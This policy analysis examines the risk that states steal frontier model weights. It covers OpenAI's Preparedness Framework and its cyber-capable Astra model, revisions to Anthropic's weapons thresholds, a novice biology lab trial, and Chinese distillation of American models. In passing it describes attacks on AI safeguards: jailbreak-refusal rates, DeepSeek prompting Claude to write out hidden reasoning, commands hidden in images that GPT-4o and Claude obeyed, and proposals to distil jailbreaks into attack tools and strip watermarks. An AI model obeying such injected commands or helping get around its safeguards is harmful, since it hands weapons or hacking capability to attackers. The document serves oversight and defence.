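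For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not yet list any. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

Astra reached that point before OpenAI had announced a new version of the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and would revise the framework. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), described the rewrite as under way. OpenAI says it encrypts Astra's checkpoints, restricts access to them, limits what data can leave its systems and watches specifically for attempts to copy the weights. These measures are useful,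 but an outsider can't tell from them which attackers the weights should be able to withstand.

The framework's security measures are meant to stop "external and internal adversaries", and it does not name foreign governments among them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with American and European laws, also covers encryption, staff screening and approval by several people, but does not mention state attackers. The system card discusses theft of the weights without naming an attacker.

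OpenAI has considered governments as users of its models. The system card includes state programmes among the possible makers of biological weapons, and its cyber analysis covers "well-resourced actors". The company also has teams for threat intelligence and insider risk, and it has good reason to keep some of its defences secret. It may be preparing for theft by a foreign intelligence service, but its published policies don't commit it to doing so.

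Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, left a larger gap. It kept cyber operations under assessment but didn't set a required level of security for them. Anthropic could have judged a model too good at hacking to sell without being required, on those grounds, to protect its weights any better.

### What theft does to the restrictions

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests. In a test, it refused 91.5 percent of prompts designed to get around refusals, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also uses classifiers, monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to customers it considers risky. Vetted defenders can apply to a programme called Daybreak Blue, which relaxes some of the limits.

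OpenAI's figures give an idea of how much ability these safeguards hold back. When OpenAI asked Astra to write exploits that prove a flaw is real, the model completed 2.4 percent of the tasks with standard access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI decides who can use Astra for this work, but someone with the weights would not need its permission.

A thief might not have to train away Astra's refusals. OpenAI has made "helpful-only" test versions of the model that largely lack them, and a thief could steal one of those.

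A developer can neither monitor nor withdraw stolen weights. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that cyber misuse is fairly low-stakes for models that customers use over the internet, because small cases would probably come first and the developer could then withdraw the model. That argument is reasonable for criminals with accounts, but it doesn't hold for anyone who has stolen the weights.

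A state could not rent Mythos Preview openly, so it would have to break into a partner's account or steal the weights. A company that withholds a model for being too good at hacking therefore needs to protect the weights at least as carefully as it chooses the users.

Because OpenAI sells access to Astra, it has to run the model on enough machines to serve its customers, which probably gives a thief more places to try to steal it from. But those customers can use Astra to strengthen their own defences, within the limits OpenAI sets.

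### Can defenders repair the flaws first?

OpenAI argues that defenders should get these models so they can find and fix flaws before attackers find them. It acknowledges in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that attackers are using the same abilities. If defenders move fast enough, they will already have fixed the flaws that a state could find with a stolen copy of Astra.

Astra can also help defenders. OpenAI had it write repairs for the flaws it found in the browser and the operating system, and promptly reported the flaws to the makers. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed all the tasks in OpenAI's test of finding, analysing and repairing flaws. A software company can also search its own code before releasing it, when no thief has had a chance to look, and repeat the search as often as it likes.

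Repeating the search helps the maker, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that a model can find, and each full search has an even chance of finding any one of them. A thief who searches once will find about 50. If the maker has also searched once, it will have missed about 25 of those. If it has searched five times, it will have missed only one or two. The calculation assumes that searches are independent, which real ones aren't, since some flaws are harder to find than others. But a thief and a maker who use the same model will tend to miss the same flaws, which favours the maker.

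Defenders also get newer models. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best available model would handle tasks about six times as long after a year. AISI warns that the trend is uncertain, and the latest models have improved faster. If progress continues at roughly this pace, a stolen model will quickly fall behind defenders who keep adopting newer models.

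Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A software maker can publish a patch in a day, but some customers may take months to install it. The patch also helps attackers, because it shows them which part of the program was broken. ExploitBench gives a model both the flaw and the patch, and Astra's perfect score suggests that turning these into an attack is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for this kind of software. The automated server that Google found, with comments in Russian, worked in much the same way. So when defenders find more flaws, customers who update promptly become safer, but the rest may be in more danger than before.

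Old equipment is harder to protect. The controllers in power stations and waterworks can stay in service for decades, sometimes after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them, and operators may be reluctant to shut down a plant to install an update. Even with the best model, a defender can find a flaw in such a controller and have no way to repair it. Defenders can still isolate the controller from other networks, but that requires money and planning more than AI. This makes the newer Mythos checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower worrying, even though the simulation had no active defenders.

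A state that saves the flaws it finds for a crisis risks a defender finding and repairing them first. With a stolen model, it can keep searching new versions of the software for replacements. It can also use a flaw immediately to enter a network, install a hidden way back in and wait there. Repairing the flaw later does not remove the intruder. The defender then has to find someone who is already inside, and the model that found the flaw is little help with that. Irregular's result on evasion is somewhat reassuring, since Astra barely improved at that part of the job.

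All of this assumes that defenders have the model. When OpenAI released Astra, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of the requests in a broader test of advanced hacking tasks, because OpenAI intends to block most of them. OpenAI also restricts access in some countries it considers high-risk, so a thief could choose victims who have never been allowed to use the model. The restrictions are a sensible way to keep criminals from using the model for attacks, but they increase the advantage of a state that steals it.

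The argument that defenders can move first is strongest for browsers and phones, whose makers have money, skilled staff and automatic updates. It is much weaker for small hospitals and water companies. Their networks are also more like the weakly defended ones that AISI thinks Mythos Preview can already attack.

### A criminal's gain and a state's

A criminal group that steals one of these models gains hacking skill. Most gangs don't employ anyone who can write an exploit for a current browser, so they have to buy one or use older flaws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses this kind of attacker in the middle of its three cyber levels, which describes a model that gives substantial help to "small organizations".

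The most capable states already have people who can do this work. Astra's failure on Irregular's hardest problems suggests it doesn't yet surpass the best human teams, although nobody has published a direct comparison. A smaller intelligence service would gain more skill than those states would. North Korea's hackers, for example, would surely welcome a new browser exploit every few days.

The gain in speed is harder to judge because OpenAI reported that Astra needed 41 hours for its browser exploit but gave no figure for a human team. Although saving a few weeks would matter little in an operation that a state has been preparing for years, it would matter a great deal just after a software maker releases a patch, when an attacker must act before victims install it.

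For a major power, the largest gain is probably in the number of attacks it can run at once. Attacking 1,000 small companies with networks like The Last Ones, at 20 hours each, would keep ten experts busy for about a year. China could easily spare ten experts, so saving their wages would hardly matter. But they could attack only a few companies at a time, and victims would start to warn one another. With enough computers, copies of a model could attack all 1,000 in a day.

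The attempts would be cheap. The NCSC put the cost of one full attempt with an early-2026 model at about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so trying the whole list would cost about £65,000. Getting enough hardware would be harder. If every attempt used AISI's full 100 million tokens, the state would need a substantial data centre to process more than a million tokens per second and finish within a day. A state without one could spread the break-ins over several weeks and save only the final, destructive step for the chosen day.

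The need for human review would still limit some of these operations. Espionage against 1,000 companies produces more stolen documents than analysts can read, and the operators of GTG-1002 had to check Claude's findings even with about 30 targets. Sabotage doesn't require that review, so a stolen model would add most to a plan to disrupt many poorly defended organisations at once, which is also the use that AISI's tests measure best.

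This kind of gain fits OpenAI's reasons for tracking an ability. Its Preparedness Framework covers harms that an attacker previously could not cause at all, as well as harms it could not cause at the same scale or cost. A state that goes from attacking 20 networks to attacking 1,000 fits the second category, even if its hackers have learned nothing new.

The framework also lists OpenAI's own infrastructure as a possible target of a Critical model. A state could steal Astra, then use it to break into OpenAI again and steal the next model. OpenAI could defend itself with that newer model, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. If the second theft still succeeded, the state would have a better weapon and would have narrowed the gap in AI capability.

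## Anthropic's thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Anthropic has published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and revises it often. The policy sets out which abilities make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, including better protection of the weights. From March 2025 to February 2026, it included a capability threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic has since rewritten that threshold twice, and the current wording no longer mentions states.

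A biological weapon can kill people even if the state that made it never catches up in AI, and a few dozen scientists need little hardware to ask a model questions. The hard part is estimating how much the model would add to what those scientists can already do.

### A threshold for state programmes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. To assess this, Anthropic imagined attackers with money and up to a year, but no special expertise, and compared what they could do using the model with what they could do using the online resources available in 2023.

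The CBRN-4 threshold concerned "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". A model could reach it by designing new weapons, substantially speeding up existing work or greatly lowering the technical barriers. Anthropic's more specific working definition was a model that brings a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons team.

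Anthropic added CBRN-4 in version 2.1, in March 2025, to clarify which abilities would need more than its existing safeguards. Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). CBRN-3 required ASL-3, which covers both misuse by customers and theft of the weights. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 but never specified those safeguards, saying only that they would protect the weights against states.

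ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most dishonest employees. It is also meant to stop state hackers who attack many organisations at once with ordinary methods, but not those who single out Anthropic. The company left them out because it expected its tests to confirm that a CBRN-3 model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is reasonable for a model that can only bring beginners up to a basic level, because a state that can mount a targeted attack on Anthropic can presumably hire people with science degrees.

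In May 2025, version 2.2 also excluded employees who can access the systems that process the weights. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a way around a model's refusals on almost any subject, is more likely than theft to cause that. The company added that few employees could steal the model. But a state programme needs only one employee to steal one copy, so this reasoning does not apply to CBRN-4.

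### From state programmes to scarce specialists

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the CBRN thresholds with two, CB-1 and CB-2, that name only chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and still describes help for people with basic training. CB-2 replaced CBRN-4 and concerns new weapons, but its wording has since changed.

| Version | Whom the model helps | What help counts | Damage required |
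|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025), CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantial uplift, for example through new designs or faster work | None stated |
| 3.0 (February 2026), CB-2 | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026), CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replacing a scarce specialist, all the way from design to use | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

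Anthropic explained in a post on its website that it rewrote the policy in February partly because it had come to think that making models robust against misuse by states would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company. It also often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Neither the post nor the policy's changelog explains why the weapons thresholds stopped mentioning states or nuclear weapons.

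Dropping the word "state" may not matter much, since a team can work for a government. The May revision made a bigger change, which is that a model now reaches CB-2 only if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Footnotes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describe the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide.

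In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explained only that the new threshold better tracks "the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic considers the revision a clarification. The July changelog lists five changes, none of them to the weapons thresholds.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the threshold now covers replacing experts but no other way a model could help. The omission matters most for states. Suppose a government already employs competent weapons scientists, and a stolen model lets them finish a weapon in two years instead of six. CBRN-4 explicitly counted that kind of acceleration. Version 3.0 would probably have counted it as significant help if the weapon was destructive enough. Under the current wording it might not count,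 because the model sped up the experts' work without replacing them.

The revision also made CB-2 easier to reach in one respect, since a weapon now only has to be as destructive as COVID-19. Many weapons a government might want are far less destructive than that. A disease that spreads like COVID-19 would probably reach the attacker's own population, so a state might prefer a poison for killing dissidents, a chemical for use on a battlefield or a disease that ruins a neighbour's harvest. Anthropic deliberately limits the policy to catastrophic risks, so a model could be very useful for these smaller attacks without reaching either threshold.

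### The advice to industry and Anthropic's own plan

Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. For models that reach CB-2, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that stolen weights would not make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely. It thinks this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers.

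The right security level depends on how capable the strongest plausible attackers are, excluding any bound by a credible system that enforces the same safety rules. No such system exists today, so China and Russia both count as potential attackers. If they joined one, developers could plan for weaker attackers. SL4 would not be enough if a leading intelligence service made stealing a model for a weapons programme one of its top priorities.

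Anthropic's own, more modest plan for CB-2 is to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to a wider range of dangerous uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and share its findings with policymakers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent summary, lists this plan among the measures Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do.

So Anthropic recommends security against leading state hackers but commits itself only to a standard that excluded targeted attacks by states. Its reasons for excluding those attacks at CBRN-3 do not apply to CB-2. A CBRN-3 model would add little to what state attackers could already do, and the main danger came from large numbers of users. A CB-2 model would, by definition, help a well-resourced team, and one such team with a single copy would be enough to create the danger.

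Anthropic may do more than it has promised. ASL-3 is a minimum, and the company reported in April 2026 that it had started research projects on much stronger security. The older policy was also less strict than it looked. Anthropic had never defined ASL-4, and a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances until it can make the kind of safety argument it recommends to others. But that promise applies to models that have largely automated AI research, so reaching CB-2 would not trigger it.

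### Mythos 5 falls just short

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, two weeks after revising CB-2. The company treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, as it did with earlier models. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before.

The company also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. It expects the model to speed up expert teams that are developing new biological weapons and to materially improve their chances of success. This assessment is close to the wording of the old thresholds, which covered significant help to such teams in version 3.0 and substantial acceleration in version 2.2. Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of version 3.0, which required a more destructive weapon, but Anthropic would have found that harder to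 argue. The timing doesn't show that the company changed the threshold to suit the model. Anthropic also added classifiers to Fable 5 that block advanced biology, even though it had decided that the model was below CB-2.

Anthropic's best evidence of what the model does for experts comes from a planning exercise about a crop disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the pairs with a general microbiologist produced better plans than all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. The graders estimated that this work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

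Anthropic takes the result as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six pairs, luck could have produced the same ranking even if specialists still had an advantage. No pair worked without the model, so the graders had to guess how much time it saved. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory or a field.

In another exercise, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages but got the least help with acquiring and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps.

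Anthropic also gave seven chemists with PhDs access to the model and compared them with three who had only the internet. The chemists with the model did significantly better. They devised attacks that looked plausible on paper, but the model could not solve the problems of making a chemical in quantity. It also made arithmetic errors and presented invented numbers as confidently as those it had looked up.

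In the exercises, Mythos 5 combined published knowledge well but rarely produced a new idea that reviewers found convincing. It favoured complicated designs, gave optimistic timelines and sometimes carried out plans after noticing that they were flawed. These weaknesses are part of why Anthropic placed the model below CB-2, since a world-leading specialist would be expected to catch such mistakes. A state's own competent scientists can also catch many of them, so the weaknesses would be less of an obstacle to a state programme that wanted only a fast and knowledgeable assistant.

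MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines a later model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. The review notes that this conclusion rests mostly on exercises with people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few participants, it is hard to be confident that the model is either above or below the threshold, and Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 puts that earlier model near it.

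Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that tried hard would have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are prioritising this, and it considers the risk no higher than for other models on the market. That is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders rarely know an intelligence service's priorities, and those can change much faster than a company can improve its security.

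A spy might be able to get help with biological weapons from an AI model without stealing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that the classifiers meant to block such help did not run on its contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. An agent among the contractors could have asked questions that a classifier might have blocked for an ordinary customer, though this doesn't mean that a state took advantage of the gap. The gap closed before Anthropic released Mythos 5.

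### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All of these exercises produced plans. The best public evidence of what people can do at a laboratory bench is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

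The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

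Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed all three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6, so the result is compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a great help.

The researchers had assumed that far more people would finish, 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few finishing, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

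The AI group did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit. The researchers chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

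The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells instead of only describing it.

The trial is useful evidence about CB-1. It suggests that in mid-2025 a terrorist with a science degree and a chatbot would still have struggled with the laboratory work, although newer models may help more. It provides little evidence about states. Most participants failed because they had to learn laboratory work from scratch without a teacher, and a state programme with trained staff doesn't have that problem. Its scientists would also ask a model harder questions and be better at spotting a wrong sequence.

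That could make the benefit larger or smaller than it was for novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more out of models because they know what to ask and can judge the answers. In Anthropic's chemistry exercises, the model gave more help to people with more expertise. But experts already know much of what a model could tell them. The trial included no experts, so it cannot show whether they would benefit more or less than novices, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

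A similar trial with experienced scientists would be more informative about states, especially if one group used the best open-weight model. No public study seems to have measured how much a model helps an actual weapons programme, and any government able to run one would have good reasons to keep the results secret.

### Do states already have the experts?

The usual argument is that states have the least to gain from a model because they already employ experts. A terrorist group may not have anyone who can grow a virus, while a major power has many virologists, suitable laboratories and people who can keep secrets. For such a state, a stolen model would mostly save time. If its leaders have decided against building a biological weapon, the model is unlikely to change their minds.

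This argument works fairly well for the United States, Russia or China, but it relies on all experts being equivalent. Any government can hire biology PhDs, but very few can hire one of the few hundred specialists Anthropic has in mind. A state under sanctions would find it even harder, because it may be unable to recruit abroad. Its scientists may also be unable to discuss problems openly with colleagues in other countries, and a private copy of a model would let them ask about anything without revealing what they are working on. Several of the experts who tested Mythos 5 told Anthropic that it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

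A small programme may also have poor equipment, few production facilities and no safe place to test a weapon. A model helps less with these, which fits the finding that teams got the least help with acquiring and producing a biological agent. A programme could therefore get much better advice and still fail to make anything. The states with the most to gain probably have decent laboratories and staff but lack the specialists to design something new, which is close to what CBRN-4 originally described.

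Anthropic's thresholds compare a model with the world of 2023, so they don't measure what theft would add to the open-weight models that rival states can already download. That baseline makes sense for tracking how much danger AI has added in total, but whether a model crosses CB-2 doesn't determine whether it is worth stealing. None of Anthropic's human exercises compared Mythos 5 with an open-weight model.

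The small and middling programmes that would benefit most may not have the world's best hackers, so SL4 could stop many of them unless someone else gave them the weights. Anthropic's advice to the industry is therefore a sensible target for biological weapons. The gap in the company's own plan is also more serious, because the additional attackers SL4 would protect against include those with the most to gain.

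Giving defenders the same model may not help much either. In version 2.2, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences against these weapons to improve enough to make up for the extra attackers.

### Nuclear weapons are different

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a model can supply neither. Enriching uranium takes an enrichment plant, and producing plutonium takes a reactor and a facility to separate it from the used fuel. These are expensive, take years to build and are hard to hide from satellites and inspectors. The basic physics has been public for decades, and five countries had built bombs by the mid-1960s with computers far weaker than a modern phone.

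A stolen model might still help engineers solve problems at an enrichment plant, run simulations or find suppliers willing to ignore export controls. It might also help a state that already has fissile material design a weapon, although by then the state has probably trained its own designers. In each case the model would save time or prevent mistakes, but only for a state that already had most of a weapons programme.

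The older thresholds mentioned nuclear weapons but gave little detail about them. Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4 compared teams of biologists, so it did not indicate what kind of nuclear help would meet the threshold. The company also kept a confidential list of CBRN abilities that would require stronger safeguards, and some of them may have been nuclear. In the current policy, the closest equivalent to a nuclear threshold is the one for automated research. It includes weapons development as an example, but Anthropic tests only for AI research.

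Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between. The ingredients are usually easier to get than enriched uranium, and many countries have a chemical industry, but making large amounts safely takes skill and equipment. Anthropic's chemists had this difficulty even when working only on paper. A state with an established chemical industry is therefore better placed to use a stolen model's advice than one that would have to build its first plant.

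Leaving nuclear weapons out of the thresholds is defensible for now, though Anthropic should have explained the omission. Controls on nuclear material and enrichment equipment matter far more than the security of model weights for stopping a state from building its first bomb.

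## American model outputs in Chinese military research

The most direct public evidence of what a foreign military wants from American AI models comes from Chinese research papers. In mid-2026, Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Some describe military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. NDTV carried Reuters' story as *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Jamestown's Sunny Cheung published his own analysis, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, on 30 July 2026.

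In these papers, researchers used distillation, which does not require stolen weights. American officials accuse Chinese AI companies of using it too, on a much larger scale, to build better commercial models.

### How distillation works

Distillation uses a teacher model to train a student model, which can usually already read and write. The student's developer writes questions about the task it should learn, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. The developer then removes or corrects bad answers. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of China's paramilitary police, collected eight answers per question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. A team at Guizhou Minzu University kept only answers that agreed with one another.

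The developer then trains the student to reproduce the saved answers one token at a time. If the teacher's next word was "zero" and the student gave that word a 10 percent chance, training changes the student's weights slightly to raise the chance. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is about 2.3 at 10 percent and 0.1 at 90 percent. After enough of these corrections, the student answers similar questions much as the teacher would, without access to the teacher.

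A student model learns more from worked examples than from bare answers, so distillers also want the teacher model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Companies often hide these steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. That reasoning may not match how Claude reached the answer, but it is still a worked example. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which lets a student model learn by trial and error.

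Distillation is not unusual in itself. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Flash series.

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so the new model picks up only the abilities those outputs show. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers "selected capabilities" and doesn't make anyone independent of frontier AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in an April memo quoted by Asia Times that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". A stolen copy of the weights, by contrast, has all of the original's abilities, including any the thief hasn't thought to ask about.

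The difference is greatest for abilities that the developer withholds, because a distiller has to get every request past the refusals and classifiers. Outsiders can't distill a model that isn't on sale. They can still use the outputs of models that are on sale to train their own in ordinary programming, and some of that skill probably carries over to hacking.

One advantage of distillation for an army is that the student model can be small enough to run on a drone. So a state that stole a frontier model might also distil it. The stolen copy would be a better teacher than a model it paid to use, because its engineers could see the probability of every possible next word, while paying customers usually see only the words the model outputs.

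### What the papers describe

Cheung analysed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen military cases. Neither has explained how they chose the papers or how many they left out, so the total can't be used to estimate what share of Chinese military research relies on American models.

The clearest case comes from Unit 96941 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Its researchers wanted a program that could summarise source code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. In their 2025 paper, they reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

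It is less clear why the unit wanted the summaries. Reuters describes it as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, but Cheung thinks, based on the unit's number, that it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. A tool that explains code could help a hacker understand someone else's software or an engineer maintain old missile software.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that sorts text. They proposed using the program to monitor social media and moderate content. That would help a government watch its own citizens, but it isn't obviously a military use.

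Other papers treat American models as targets. A team at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. Several of Cheung's notes seem to be attached to the wrong papers, but one title fits this experiment and concerns attack and defence in military command systems. So the researchers may have been as worried about China's own systems as about anyone else's. A survey from the PLA's Army Engineering University proposes taking methods for breaking a model's safeguards and distilling them into small tools that could attack continuously.

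Some researchers want to hide where a student model's abilities came from. Developers can put watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns, into a model's output, and these sometimes survive in a student trained on it. A paper by researchers from the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Information Engineering University outlines ways to remove watermarks while keeping the abilities. Cheung also cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China. His own note on it describes a way to get a tampered model past the defences of a system that several parties train together, so he overstates when he calls the paper an explicit attempt to conceal a model's origins.

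The uses closest to combat have the weakest connection to American models. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could navigate and choose targets when they lose communications. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters names no American teacher model in either case. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group has used distillation to fit face recognition into street cameras. According to Cheung, most research on such public security uses seems to involve Chinese teacher models.

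### From a paper to a fielded system

These papers describe experiments and proposals. None of the ones that Reuters and Cheung recount in detail shows that a military unit uses the finished system. Academics everywhere like to end a paper with an impressive application, and a university team can propose a monitoring system that no one in government wants.

Cheung argues that the papers show the minimum China can do, because they appear one to two years after the experiments, which used models from 2023 and 2024, and because the PLA has reasons not to publish its best work. He is probably right that some research stays secret, but outsiders can't infer from the published papers how much there is or whether any of it works.

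The researchers picked cheap teacher models that were good enough for a narrow job. GPT-3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model by 2024, and Haiku was the smallest in its family. A stolen frontier model would have added little for jobs like these.

Chinese military researchers have noticed that American models aren't the only ones at risk. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University published a paper on the threat of distillation that proposed ways to mask what a model's public outputs reveal about it.

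### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges with Claude, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot AI had over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek had about 150,000, or less than 1 percent of the total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and other companies' observations, and linked some of them to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this.

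In a letter the same month, quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI told members of the House China committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil the models of OpenAI and other American companies.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. In a joint advisory, the agencies accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that DeepSeek allegedly ran campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and that Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known training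 cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it got by distillation.

A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed several Chinese models' built-in identities and asked what they were. Alibaba's Qwen-Max replied that Anthropic had created it, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI. These answers suggest that the models may have been trained on American models' outputs, but they could have picked up the names without a deliberate campaign, because the internet is full of conversations with American chatbots.

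It is also hard to say how much distillation helped. The agencies call it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. But Cheung, who has little sympathy for the companies, describes its role in China's AI industry as "not decisive".

The accusers claim less about the Chinese government than the headlines suggest. Anthropic blamed the three companies and warned that foreign developers can pass distilled capabilities to military and intelligence services, but didn't claim to have seen this happen. Kratsios's memo of 23 April, as quoted in PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" and named no company. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* presented this as an accusation against China itself.

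The September advisory makes the strongest claim, describing the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web points out, a government can be aware of what its companies are doing without having directed it. By September, anyone who followed the news was aware of the accusations.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the advisory the next day, and National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) includes a full translation. The ministry called the accusation baseless in fact and in law. It described distillation as a neutral technique that model companies use worldwide and that helps developing countries benefit from AI. It also accused Washington of double standards, arguing that Chinese developers share their models openly and that American companies' own reports show they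 distil Chinese models extensively.

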